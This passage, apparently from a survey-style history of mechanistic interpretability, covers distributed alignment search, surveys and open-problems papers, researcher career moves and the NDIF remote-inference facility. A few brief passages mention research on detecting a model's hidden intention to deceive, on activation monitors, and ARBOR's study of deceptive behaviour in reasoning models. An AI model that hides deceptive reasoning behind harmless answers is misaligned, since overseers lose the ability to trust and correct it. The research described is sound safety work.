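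In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The method starts with an arbitrary rotation matrix $R$ and reserves some of the rotated coordinates for the variable in question. For a base with activations $h_b$ and a source with activations $h_s$, it computes

$$h' = R^{-1}(P_0Rh_b + P_1Rh_s)$$

where $P_1$ keeps the reserved coordinates and $P_0$ keeps the rest. The network continues from $h'$, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed.

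Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried distributed alignment search (DAS) on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60% at best.

They then went back to BERT and the inferences with "not" that Geiger, Richardson and Potts had studied in 2020. DAS again reached 100%, this time for an algorithm that stores how the two words are related. But when the researchers learned a second rotation inside the coordinates they had found, the relation split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. BERT was apparently storing both words and had not yet computed the relation. DAS had given a perfect score to a wrong description, and only the further check revealed the error.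 The same check found no such split in the network that compared pairs.

DAS is flexible enough that it could also find structure the network does not use. On small untrained networks it did no better than chance, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues took these results as reassurance that DAS cannot create behaviour from random structure, though the rise in accuracy also suggests that high scores on very wide layers need a control.

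In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues at ETH Zürich and EPFL in Switzerland generalized the objection. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if researchers may use any function in place of a rotation, any network can match any algorithm. This does not refute DAS, which allows only rotations, but it means that a DAS result is only as reliable as the assumption that networks store information linearly. The Othello researchers had faced the same choice between a simple probe that might miss something and a powerful one that might compute the answer itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines another concern, that swaps can put a network into states it would not reach in normal use.

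The Stanford group extended the method in two directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies it to Alpaca, a language model with about seven billion weights, and introduces a way to learn how many coordinates each variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, describes activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in the theory's terms. Its formal publication took more than two years, from submission to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2023 to publication in May 2025.

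### Physicists, statisticians and linguists

Physicists like small systems that they can describe with equations. Max Tegmark's group at MIT began by using AI for physics. His student Ziming Liu said in AIVO's *AI + Science* that they later switched to using physics to understand AI because they felt there was more to do there. One of their papers, listed under 2024 in ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max*, is about how a transformer models a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Liu finished his PhD in 2025 and took the approach to Beijing. Tsinghua University's *Ziming LIU* lists him as an assistant professor whose interests include grokking and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training.

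Other theorists want a physics of neural networks alongside mechanistic interpretability. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a "learning mechanics" that would predict broad statistics of training from first principles. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and hope that it and learning mechanics will support each other. Eric Michaud, a co-author, worked on interpretability at MIT and is now at the Astera Institute.

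Two groups with more mathematical interests won the top prizes at the 2024 ICML workshop. Victor Veitch's group at the University of Chicago, which has a background in statistics and causal inference, came first with a geometric account of concepts in language models, in which the direction for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Michael Hahn's group at Saarland University in Germany came second with InversionView, which generates many inputs that give nearly the same activation. Researchers infer what information the activation encodes from what those inputs have in common.

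Many of the other university researchers are computational linguists. Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University had described MLP layers as stores of keys and values before the ROME paper used that description. Najoung Kim, a linguist at Boston University, studies whether language models keep track of where things are when a text describes them being moved. Her colleague Aaron Mueller worked in NLP and then in Bau's lab before joining Boston University. At Oxford, Fazl Barez and Philip Torr, a computer vision professor, have studied what language models learn from human feedback.

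These groups work together more than their backgrounds suggest. Bau, Belinkov, Andreas and Wattenberg co-wrote a 2024 paper on how language models represent relations between things, and ML Anthology's *Geiger, Atticus* page lists 2026 papers he wrote with Geva, Belinkov and Bau.

### Moving between universities and companies

Bau gives the later jobs of three former postdocs. Mueller became a professor, Samuel Marks went to Anthropic, and Chris Wendler joined the company World Labs. Stanford CoCoLab, the group of DAS co-author Noah Goodman, lists one former student at Anthropic and another on the faculty of UC San Diego. Bau moved in the opposite direction, from Google to MIT. Wattenberg and Viégas also came to Harvard from Google, but Wattenberg still works part-time for Google DeepMind, and IAPP's *Fernanda Viégas* describes Viégas as a principal scientist at Google. Labs choose whom to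 list on their pages, so these cases show that people move in both directions between universities and companies, but not which direction is more common.

In early 2026 Fel was about to leave for Goodfire, a small company that specialises in interpretability. He told Lang that he could continue his own research there for at least three years, that he wanted to work with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who was already there, and that he could make more of a difference in a small company. Universities usually count the freedom to choose one's research as an advantage of theirs. John (2026), in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*, reports that Saphra, co-author of *Mechanistic?*, praised the Kempner for this freedom when she left in June 2026. But fellowships are temporary, and she moved to an assistant professorship at Boston University.

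Training programmes provide another way into the field. MATS, which grew out of the AI safety community, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. An early cohort spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley, according to MATS's page about a former participant, *Wes Gurnee*. Two members of that cohort later founded research organisations outside universities, Apollo Research and Timaeus. Andy Arditi, who worked on language models' refusals at MATS, is now one of Bau's PhD students. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a MATS project with Bau and Marks among its co-authors, used Othello in a new way, to test SAEs. Researchers usually cannot tell whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody has a list of them, but in a model trained on Othello or chess they can check for facts such as "there is a knight on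 F3".

When someone like Fel or Marks leaves, a university loses a researcher who might also have supervised the next students. The collaboration can still continue. For example, Lubana, Rager and colleagues, who include two MATS fellows as well as Fel, Mueller, Wattenberg and Viégas, questioned whether SAEs suit language at all, because SAEs treat the concepts at each point in a text as independent of what came before.

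In October 2023, two months before the end of his Stanford PhD, Geiger started a non-profit group rather than becoming a professor or joining a company. Open Philanthropy, a funder with a long-standing interest in AI risk, provided a grant to start it. The group works remotely and offers research internships to students in different countries. Several of the field's best-known academics also work for a company that builds the models. They bring universities engineering experience and contacts that a new PhD rarely has, but universities lose some independence as a result.

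## Surveys and lists of open problems, 2022 to 2025

A student who joined one of these groups at the start of 2024 had plenty to read but no obvious place to begin. Bereska and Gavves (2024) found the most accessible introductions only in blogs and lists. Their survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, was the first of four that appeared between April and August of that year. In January 2025, a larger group published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which set out what the field had not yet solved. By then researchers largely shared a vocabulary and reading list, but they had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

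### The surveys and their authors

Before universities had adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability", Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI*. They surveyed methods that explain a network's internal parts, which they called inner interpretability, with a chapter each on weights, neurons, subnetworks and internal representations. The chapter on subnetworks covered circuits, sparsity and modularity. Räuker and colleagues, two of whom worked at MIT, judged interpretability research "largely unproductive" and wanted tools that would help engineers find and fix faults.

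The 2024 surveys gave circuits and features much more prominence. Bereska and Gavves, both at the University of Amsterdam, presented the field as a contribution to AI safety and set out its main ideas as numbered definitions and hypotheses. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is a technical introduction organized around two tasks: locating the parts of a model responsible for a prediction, and decoding the information those parts hold.

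*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a guide for beginners such as new doctoral students. It organises the subject by research question and gives a procedure for each, covering how to find features, how to find circuits, and how to check whether either recurs in other models (universality). *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from causal mediation analysis, the statistical method that Vig and colleagues had applied to language models in 2020. It sorts studies by the unit that researchers intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, and by how they search for the units that matter.

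Mechanistic interpretability had taken shape mostly outside universities, but 20 of the 24 people who wrote these four surveys gave a university affiliation. Eight of those 20 were at Northeastern, where Bau works.

### Six places for one method

These papers all cover activation patching (swapping activations between inputs to see whether the output changes) or closely related methods, but they classify such methods differently.

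| Survey | How it divides the subject | Where activation patching goes |
|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | Part of the network, then during or after training | Related methods that disable or disturb neurons come under individual neurons |
| Bereska and Gavves | Observation or intervention | Intervention, with the ratings "local" and "partial" |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Locating behaviour or decoding information | Locating behaviour |
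| Rai and colleagues | Features, circuits and universality | Techniques based on intervention |
| Mueller and colleagues | Unit of intervention and method of search | Exhaustive search through a finite set of units |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Methods, applications and social questions | Methods, as a way to describe a component's effect on later ones |

The choice affects what counts as an improvement. If patching is a way to locate behaviour, it improves when it finds the right components with less work. Ferrando and colleagues list the obstacles. Someone has to design the corrupted sentences, someone who knows the task has to inspect the results, and other components may take over from the one under test, as the backup heads did in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Patching is also slow, because each component needs its own run of the model, and a model has far more neurons than heads. A faster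 method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of a swap from a gradient:

$$m(\tilde{h}) - m(h) \approx (\tilde{h} - h) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

Here $m$ is the score of interest, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", $h$ is a component's activation, and $\tilde{h}$ is its replacement. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every connection in the model. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, so it can miss components that matter.

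Mueller and colleagues see speed as only part of the problem. Exhaustive search works on a finite list, such as all the heads or all the neurons, but a model's activations contain infinitely many directions, and its features may lie along any of them. Testing every head faster helps little if heads are the wrong units. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend looking for better units, including groups of components that span several layers.

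Researchers disagree more sharply about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bereska and Gavves rate them "comprehensive" because an SAE tries to break down everything the activations hold, while a single patch tests one component. Mueller and colleagues class them as a search for correlations. Researchers have no list of the true features to check an SAE against, so they judge it by how accurately it reconstructs the activations. If Bereska and Gavves are right, a more accurate SAE brings a full account of the model closer, whereas on Mueller and colleagues' view it supplies better candidates that someone still has to test. Sharkey and colleagues apply a similar standard to patching, treating its results as hypotheses about a component that need a separate check.

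Academic publishing may have encouraged so many schemes, because a survey has to offer something new. Räuker and colleagues explain how their survey differs from earlier ones, and Rai and colleagues include a table comparing theirs with three others. In 2025 Kowalska and Kwaśnicka used the same split between observation and intervention as Bereska and Gavves, but added two further criteria and a new definition of the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, divided researchers into six orientations, such as those who want a complete account of a model and those who want whatever helps with a practical safety task.

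### Terms, notation and a reading list

The surveys agree much more on vocabulary. Ferrando and colleagues note that other papers call activation patching "causal mediation analysis", "causal tracing" or "interchange interventions", and use one name and one formula for all of them. The surveys still differ on whom to credit. Bereska and Gavves cite Meng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues as the key examples, whereas Mueller and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues. Belinkov co-wrote both the Mueller survey and the Vig paper.

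Mueller and colleagues also renamed the subject of their survey. Its original subtitle was "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability", but a later version has "Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis". The original text had distinguished causal from mechanistic interpretability on the grounds that mechanistic researchers do not always require causal evidence.

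Ferrando and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both based their notation on the residual stream of Elhage and colleagues. They write the running total after layer $l$ as $x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$, where $a^{l}$ comes from the attention heads and $f^{l}$ from the MLP. Ferrando and colleagues then extend the sum to the prediction. The model multiplies the final total by a matrix $W_U$ to get its scores, so the score for "Mary" is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP. If a head outputs $c$, its term is $c \cdot u_{\text{Mary}}$, where $u_{\text{Mary}}$ is the column of $W_U$ for "Mary". A researcher can thus calculate how much each name mover head adds to the right answer's score without running the model again. However, models rescale the final total before multiplying it by $W_U$, so the sum is exact only if the researcher treats the scale as fixed.

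The surveys also use the same examples. All four from 2024 cite Wang and colleagues' circuit and Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Rai and colleagues illustrate these with the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, an induction head finds "urs", the token that followed it the first time, and raises its score. Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

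Some of the shared sources never went through peer review. These include the induction heads study and a 2020 post in which a forum user called nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens. This technique applies $W_U$ to the activations in the middle of a model to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Rai and colleagues explain the logit lens before any other technique and give its formula. Barez and colleagues mark formally published work in orange and other work in green in their chart of the field.

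The surveys probably recorded this vocabulary more than they created it, since conference papers were using most of it by 2023. Their clearer contribution was to give academics a formal publication to cite and newcomers a longer history. Saphra and Wiegreffe had noticed that popular guides to the field often began their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. Barez and colleagues go back to 1969, and Mueller and colleagues begin with the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. That paper examines every weight and activation in a small network to see what rule the network had learned, and Mueller and colleagues call it arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study.

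### What a feature is

"Feature", the most important term in the field's vocabulary, still has no agreed definition. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that a person can interpret and that the model's activations encode. Ferrando and colleagues describe features in much the same way but say that no definition is universally accepted. Bereska and Gavves define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, and do not require that a person be able to understand them. For example, changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. The pattern the classifier responds to could be a feature under Bereska and Gavves's definition but not under Rai and colleagues'.

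Bereska and Gavves also quote an alternative definition from Anthropic, in which a feature is anything that would ideally have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons. This fits the superposition hypothesis well, but it defines features in terms of a hypothetical larger network.

Whether an SAE has succeeded can depend on how the researcher defines a feature. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the seven days of the week in a two-dimensional circle and use it to do arithmetic with days. "Tuesday" is a feature in Rai and colleagues' sense, because it is a property of the input that people understand. But Bereska and Gavves report that the model computes with the whole circle as a unit. Because an SAE is designed to find single directions, it could find all seven days and still miss how they fit together.

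### Twenty-nine authors on open problems

The open-problems paper had a different mix of authors from the 2024 surveys. Six of the 29 worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Fewer than half gave a university affiliation. The academics included Bau and Eric Todd, both at Northeastern, who had also co-written the Mueller survey; Stephen Casper, who had co-written the 2022 survey with Räuker; and Tegmark and Wattenberg. The announcement of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on LessWrong describes the paper as Apollo's synthesis of its authors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and adds that no individual author necessarily agrees with all of it. The list therefore shows what a broad group was willing to sign, but not how its members would have ranked the problems. The paper also passed academic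 review, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September 2025.

The longest of the paper's three parts covers methods. Another covers applications, such as monitoring models, controlling them and predicting their behavior. The last covers social questions, including how governments might use the results. In the methods part, Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description.

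Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the leading tool for breaking a network into the right parts in early 2025, but they lose information that the model needs. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE that had 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues also object that SAEs assume features combine by simple addition, and that they break down a network's activations without explaining the computation that produces them.

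Researchers have since developed several alternatives, which Barez and colleagues survey. Transcoders learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input, so their parts represent a step of the computation. Another approach trains the language model itself with most of its weights at zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. SAEs have also improved, and Fel's version is more stable. But Barez and colleagues still list flaws such as features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start. Researchers have more tools for this problem than they did in 2025, but they have not solved it.

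**Testing an explanation.** Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers often treat a plausible hypothesis as a conclusion. For example, a researcher might look at the 20 sentences that activate an SAE direction most strongly, see a repeated name in each, and label the direction "repeated name". The label may be wrong for the thousands of sentences that activate the direction weakly. Researchers could test the label better by using it to predict the effect of a new intervention, or test the method on a network whose mechanism is already known. Researchers who claim that an explanation is useful should also show that it beats a simpler method on a practical task.

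Mueller and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2024. They counted at least five measures for circuits alone and found that most studies devised their own tests. Shared benchmarks followed in 2025, but Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted mappings made the problem look harder that same year. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating explanations, but they devote a section to its limitations and keep evaluation on their list of open problems.

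One application Sharkey and colleagues want is inspecting a model for signs of unsafe reasoning, such as an intention to deceive, when its answers look harmless. These inspections are hard to test because researchers need cases where they already know what the model is hiding, and they have to compare what they find with what they could have learned by questioning the model.

Barez and colleagues cover several attempts at practical use, including steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and monitors that read activations. Nearly two years after the open-problems paper, they still write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that a partial explanation could give people false confidence that a model is safe.

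### What the surveys leave out

Most of these surveys give little space to computer vision, where circuits research began. Rai and colleagues cover only transformer language models, and Ferrando and colleagues concentrate on those that, like GPT-2, generate text one token at a time. These limits let them use a single notation, but readers learn little about which methods work on other kinds of network. Barez and colleagues list that question among the open problems.

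Probing, the main method of the older academic tradition, also received less attention for a while. Rai and colleagues adopted the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic", which includes probing, and urged mechanistic researchers to draw on related work outside their community. Yet they put probing in a section called "Others", with visualisation. Barez and colleagues gave it seven subsections, on topics such as controls, causal tests and when probing is appropriate.

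The 2024 surveys only briefly covered how models develop their mechanisms. Rai and colleagues, for instance, gave learning dynamics one subsection of their findings. Barez and colleagues wrote a full chapter on how features and circuits form during training and another on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. This research requires saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or the training data, but many developers release only the finished weights.

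## A publicly funded facility for studying large open models, 2024 to 2026

Most university groups cannot run the largest models, even when developers release the weights. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fill about 810 gigabytes, while a typical high-end GPU, the kind of processor that runs these models, holds 80. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to large models on their own machines, but these services return only the output, not the activations.

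Bau and his colleagues at Northeastern University built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to get around both obstacles. NDIF keeps large open-weight models running, and researchers run experiments on them over the internet. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF.

### How small the studied models were

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined which models interpretability papers use, to show that researchers needed such a facility. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey by Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded works published before 2019, works without experiments, such as surveys and tutorials, and works that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they looked up the largest open-weight model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge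 on which guessing earns 25%.

Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023. In 60.6% of the papers published since then, the largest model studied scored below 40%. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

The count is conservative because it uses the largest model in each paper, so a paper that relied mostly on GPT-2 but ran one test on a much bigger model counts as research on the bigger one. Some older models, mainly relatives of BERT, had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave them the score of the model nearest in size. This probably made little difference, since such models are small and would score poorly anyway.

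The sample is a more serious limitation. It comes from the bibliography of a single survey, which cites works to explain techniques rather than to represent the field, and it ends in 2024. The growing ratio also does not mean that researchers moved to smaller models, since it would grow even if they moved to larger ones, as long as companies' models grew faster.

The count also does not show why researchers used small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that better open models were available, and suggest that hardware and engineering difficulties kept researchers from using them. But researchers may also prefer small models because experiments run quickly and earlier papers offer results to compare with. NDIF partly tests these two explanations, because free hardware should have moved research towards larger models if hardware was the main obstacle.

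### From a researcher's code to a shared model

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for programming neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, with the prompt "The truth is the". Each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons. In layer 16 (the program counts from 0), the code sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to the value 10 at the last token. The model then inverts the meaning of its output, producing "lie", for example, instead of "truth". The experiment runs as follows:

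1. NNsight builds an empty copy of the model on the researcher's computer. The copy has the shape of every weight matrix but none of the weights, so it fits on a laptop.
2. The researcher writes three lines of code. The first opens a block and names the prompt, the second sets the three neurons, and the third marks the model's output for saving. NNsight does not carry out these instructions yet but records them as a graph.
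3. At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. A single setting in the first line, `remote=True`, tells it to do so. Without that setting, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine.
4. NDIF places the request in a queue for Llama 3.1 8B, which is already in GPU memory. When the request reaches the front, NDIF runs the prompt through the model, changes the three activations at layer 16, and lets the run finish.
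5. NDIF returns only what the researcher marked for saving, which here is the score for each possible next token. The researcher's computer looks up the word with the highest score.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the recorded instructions an intervention graph. They describe the model as a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes stand for values, such as the activations of the neurons in layer 16, and apply nodes stand for operations, such as the matrix multiplication that comes next. An experiment adds its own nodes and connects them to the model with getters, which carry values from the model into the experiment, and setters, which carry values back into the model. In the Llama example, a getter reads the activations in layer 16, an added operation sets three of them to 10, and a setter passes the altered activations to the matrix multiplication. A separate getter reads the final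 scores.

Activation patching has the same structure. In another example, the model processes "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" together. At layer 5, a getter reads the activations at the last token of "Colosseum", and a setter writes them over the activations at the last token of "Louvre". The model then predicts that the Louvre is in Rome.

A valid graph has no cycles. Let $(v, a')$ be a getter and $(u', b)$ a setter in the same intervention, where $v$ and $b$ belong to the model and $a'$ and $u'$ to the experiment. No path may lead from $b$ to $v$ or from $u'$ to $a'$. Suppose a researcher tried to copy the output of layer 20 into layer 5 within a single run. Layer 20 depends on layer 5, so the model would need the output of layer 20 before it could compute it. The condition on $b$ and $v$ forbids this, and the condition on $u'$ and $a'$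 forbids the same kind of loop inside the experiment. To make the copy, the researcher has to run the model twice, saving the output of layer 20 in the first run and inserting it into layer 5 in the second. NNsight can send both runs as one request.

Because the graph is separate from the model, many people can use one copy of the weights. NDIF applies a user's changes only during that user's run, and the next user gets the original model. Anthropic has had Garçon, an internal system for similar experiments, since 2021. Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code inside a model, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

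NDIF also lets researchers write the same code for a very large model as for a small one, without handling the extra engineering themselves. It splits a model such as Llama 3.1 405B across many GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. When an experiment changes activations that are split across several GPUs, NDIF combines the pieces, makes the change and divides them again.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a system in which users take turns using a shared model. The researchers simulated up to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once, and the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users. They planned to combine requests from several users into one run.

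According to the NNsight documentation, newer versions of the software extract the researcher's code and run it in a separate thread, which waits for the model to produce each value it needs. Copying the output of layer 20 into layer 5 still takes two runs, because the model computes layer 5 before layer 20.

### What remote access saves

On a university cluster, a researcher reserves a machine, loads the model and runs the experiment there. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed this against NDIF, using activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from Wang and colleagues' indirect object task. They used OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and Llama 3.1. These are some of their results, in seconds:

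| Model | Setup, cluster | Setup, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves time only on setup, because it has already loaded the model. Patching itself took longer through NDIF at every model size tested, because the request and the results have to cross a network. A single patch on Llama 3.1 70B takes about 3 seconds in total through NDIF and about 46 on the cluster. But each further patch is nearly 0.4 seconds faster on the cluster, so the cluster catches up after about 114 of them if the researcher sends each one to NDIF separately.

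Many studies need far more patches than that. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, and at these speeds, testing every one on a single batch would take about 2.8 hours on the cluster and 3.4 hours through NDIF. Sending many runs as one request would reduce the difference. The timings leave out the wait for a free machine on the cluster or behind other users on NDIF. NDIF is therefore most useful for short experiments and for people who have no suitable cluster.

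Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a large model's layers over many contributors' computers. Petals lets researchers alter activations only on their own machines, so the activations have to travel to the researcher and back mid-run. The two systems were about equally fast in ordinary use of a model, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it swapped the activations and calculated the score on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman's team ran private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU, so the test compares the two designs rather than the public services.

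For users with enough hardware of their own, NNsight is about as fast as other libraries. Run locally on Llama 3.1 8B, it took 0.34 seconds per patch, while three other libraries took between 0.33 and 0.35. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues advise these users to choose a library for its features and ease of use. NNsight's advantage is that a student can develop an experiment on a small model at home, then run nearly the same code on a large one at NDIF.

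### The award and the machines

NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern and said that academics had no platform of this kind. The grant runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a page on a site that tracks US government spending. NSF commits the money in stages. It began with $1,609,400 and had committed a total of $6,191,643 by August 2025, about 69% of the announced amount. In return, Northeastern promised the hosted models, the software library and a national training programme developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

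Northeastern writes the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the computers. NSF originally planned to use DeltaAI, a new cluster at NCSA. By mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six with four A40s each, all part of NCSA's Delta system. The service, which is open to researchers across the country, had 32 GPUs in total.

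The same page listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, as "warm". Presumably hot models are in memory and NDIF loads warm ones on request. The hardware makes this likely, since eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight but not for DeepSeek R1 as well. Users may therefore still have to wait for the largest models to load, and preloading would save the most time for those models.

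NDIF offers more than these four models. Earlier in 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also showed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1. Users can request other models, including copies saved during training. But NDIF can only offer models that developers release, which excludes closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without releasing their weights, and encourage them to do so.

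Access to the publicly funded machines is free. They are open only to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, while anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People who do not program can run experiments in a web application called Workbench.

At the end of 2026, the award is two-thirds of the way through its term. In *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 progress report on a wider programme that gives researchers access to AI computing, NSF still wrote that NDIF "will provide" insights into language models. People could already use the service by then, but the report did not name any findings from it.

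### Users of the software and users of the machines

NDIF's most prominent figure for its output is more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. This can include work that used the project's software but not its machines, such as a study of GPT-2 run with NNsight on a laptop. In the spring of 2026, NDIF also had a separate list of 32 papers headed "Research Using NDIF". Even this may overstate use of the machines, because NDIF asked researchers on that page to report work done with either one. Neither figure shows how many papers studied a model too large for the researchers' own hardware, which would be the best measure of what the public money bought.

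Other signs of popularity also mostly concern the software. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub can bookmark a project by giving it a star. In August 2026, Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* showed 951 stars for NNsight and 45 for the server. The difference is expected, since every user needs the library but only institutions that want to host models need the server code. NDIF also reported more than 1,200 members in its online chat community, where people can get help with the library or the server.

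NDIF's staff say that the reports they request help them track the project's impact. They also ask users to cite the paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which appeared at ICLR in 2025. Its twenty authors include several doctoral students. Publication gave the builders academic credit for engineering that might otherwise have earned them little.

Northeastern later used the facility to try a different way of doing research, in which anyone can join a project's public discussions on GitHub. Bau started the project, ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research), to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Early topics included deceptive behaviour and how models check their work and backtrack. More than 30 people had taken part by the time Northeastern University published *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative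 project to understand AI reasoning models*.

Bau told the university that laboratories normally study the same basic things in each new model separately and publish several papers with similar conclusions. ARBOR was meant to do this basic work once, in public. Bau gave no figures for the duplication, but the incentive for it is clear, since each group needs its own papers. ARBOR did not remove that incentive, because its participants also hoped to turn their discussions into published research.

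### Whether research moved to larger models

There is little sign so far that access alone has led researchers to study larger models. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of 184 papers for the years since NDIF opened. In *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster for neuroscientists, the Northeastern team cited the same 184 papers and described the result as a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly analysed models and the best ones. Repeating the count would be fairly easy, and NDIF could also publish how many requests each of its models receives.

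In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a European version of NDIF that they set up at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, with advice from Bau's team. It had eight GPUs. GPT-2 small ran on one, an eight-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 on two, and a 70-billion-weight version on the other five. Heithoff and colleagues chose 16 researchers in seven countries from 29 applicants, partly because these researchers needed a lot of computing power, and gave them free access for about six weeks in May and June 2025.

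They mostly used GPT-2 and the eight-billion-weight model, and only occasionally the largest one. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary laptop, so much of this work did not need a shared server. When Heithoff and colleagues asked what to add, participants mainly asked for modern, compact models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, although some also wanted larger ones.

Participants did not use the service mainly for large models, but this is weak evidence against the hardware explanation. The pilot was small and short, and people learning a new system sensibly begin with a model they know. Use was still rising when the pilot ended, with more than 700 requests on one day in late June. Models also occasionally froze, and downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. Few participants gave feedback. Of those who did, about half estimated that the system had saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third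 estimated 30 to 50%, and all wanted to keep their access.

Large downloads are a particular problem for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A patching experiment can calculate its score on the server and return only a few numbers, but training an SAE requires activations from a large amount of text. One layer of Llama 3.1 70B produces 8,192 numbers for every token, so its activations for 100 million tokens fill about 1.6 terabytes. NNsight can run the training on the server, which avoids the download, but participants in the German pilot complained that the service had no built-in support for SAEs or other dictionary learning methods.

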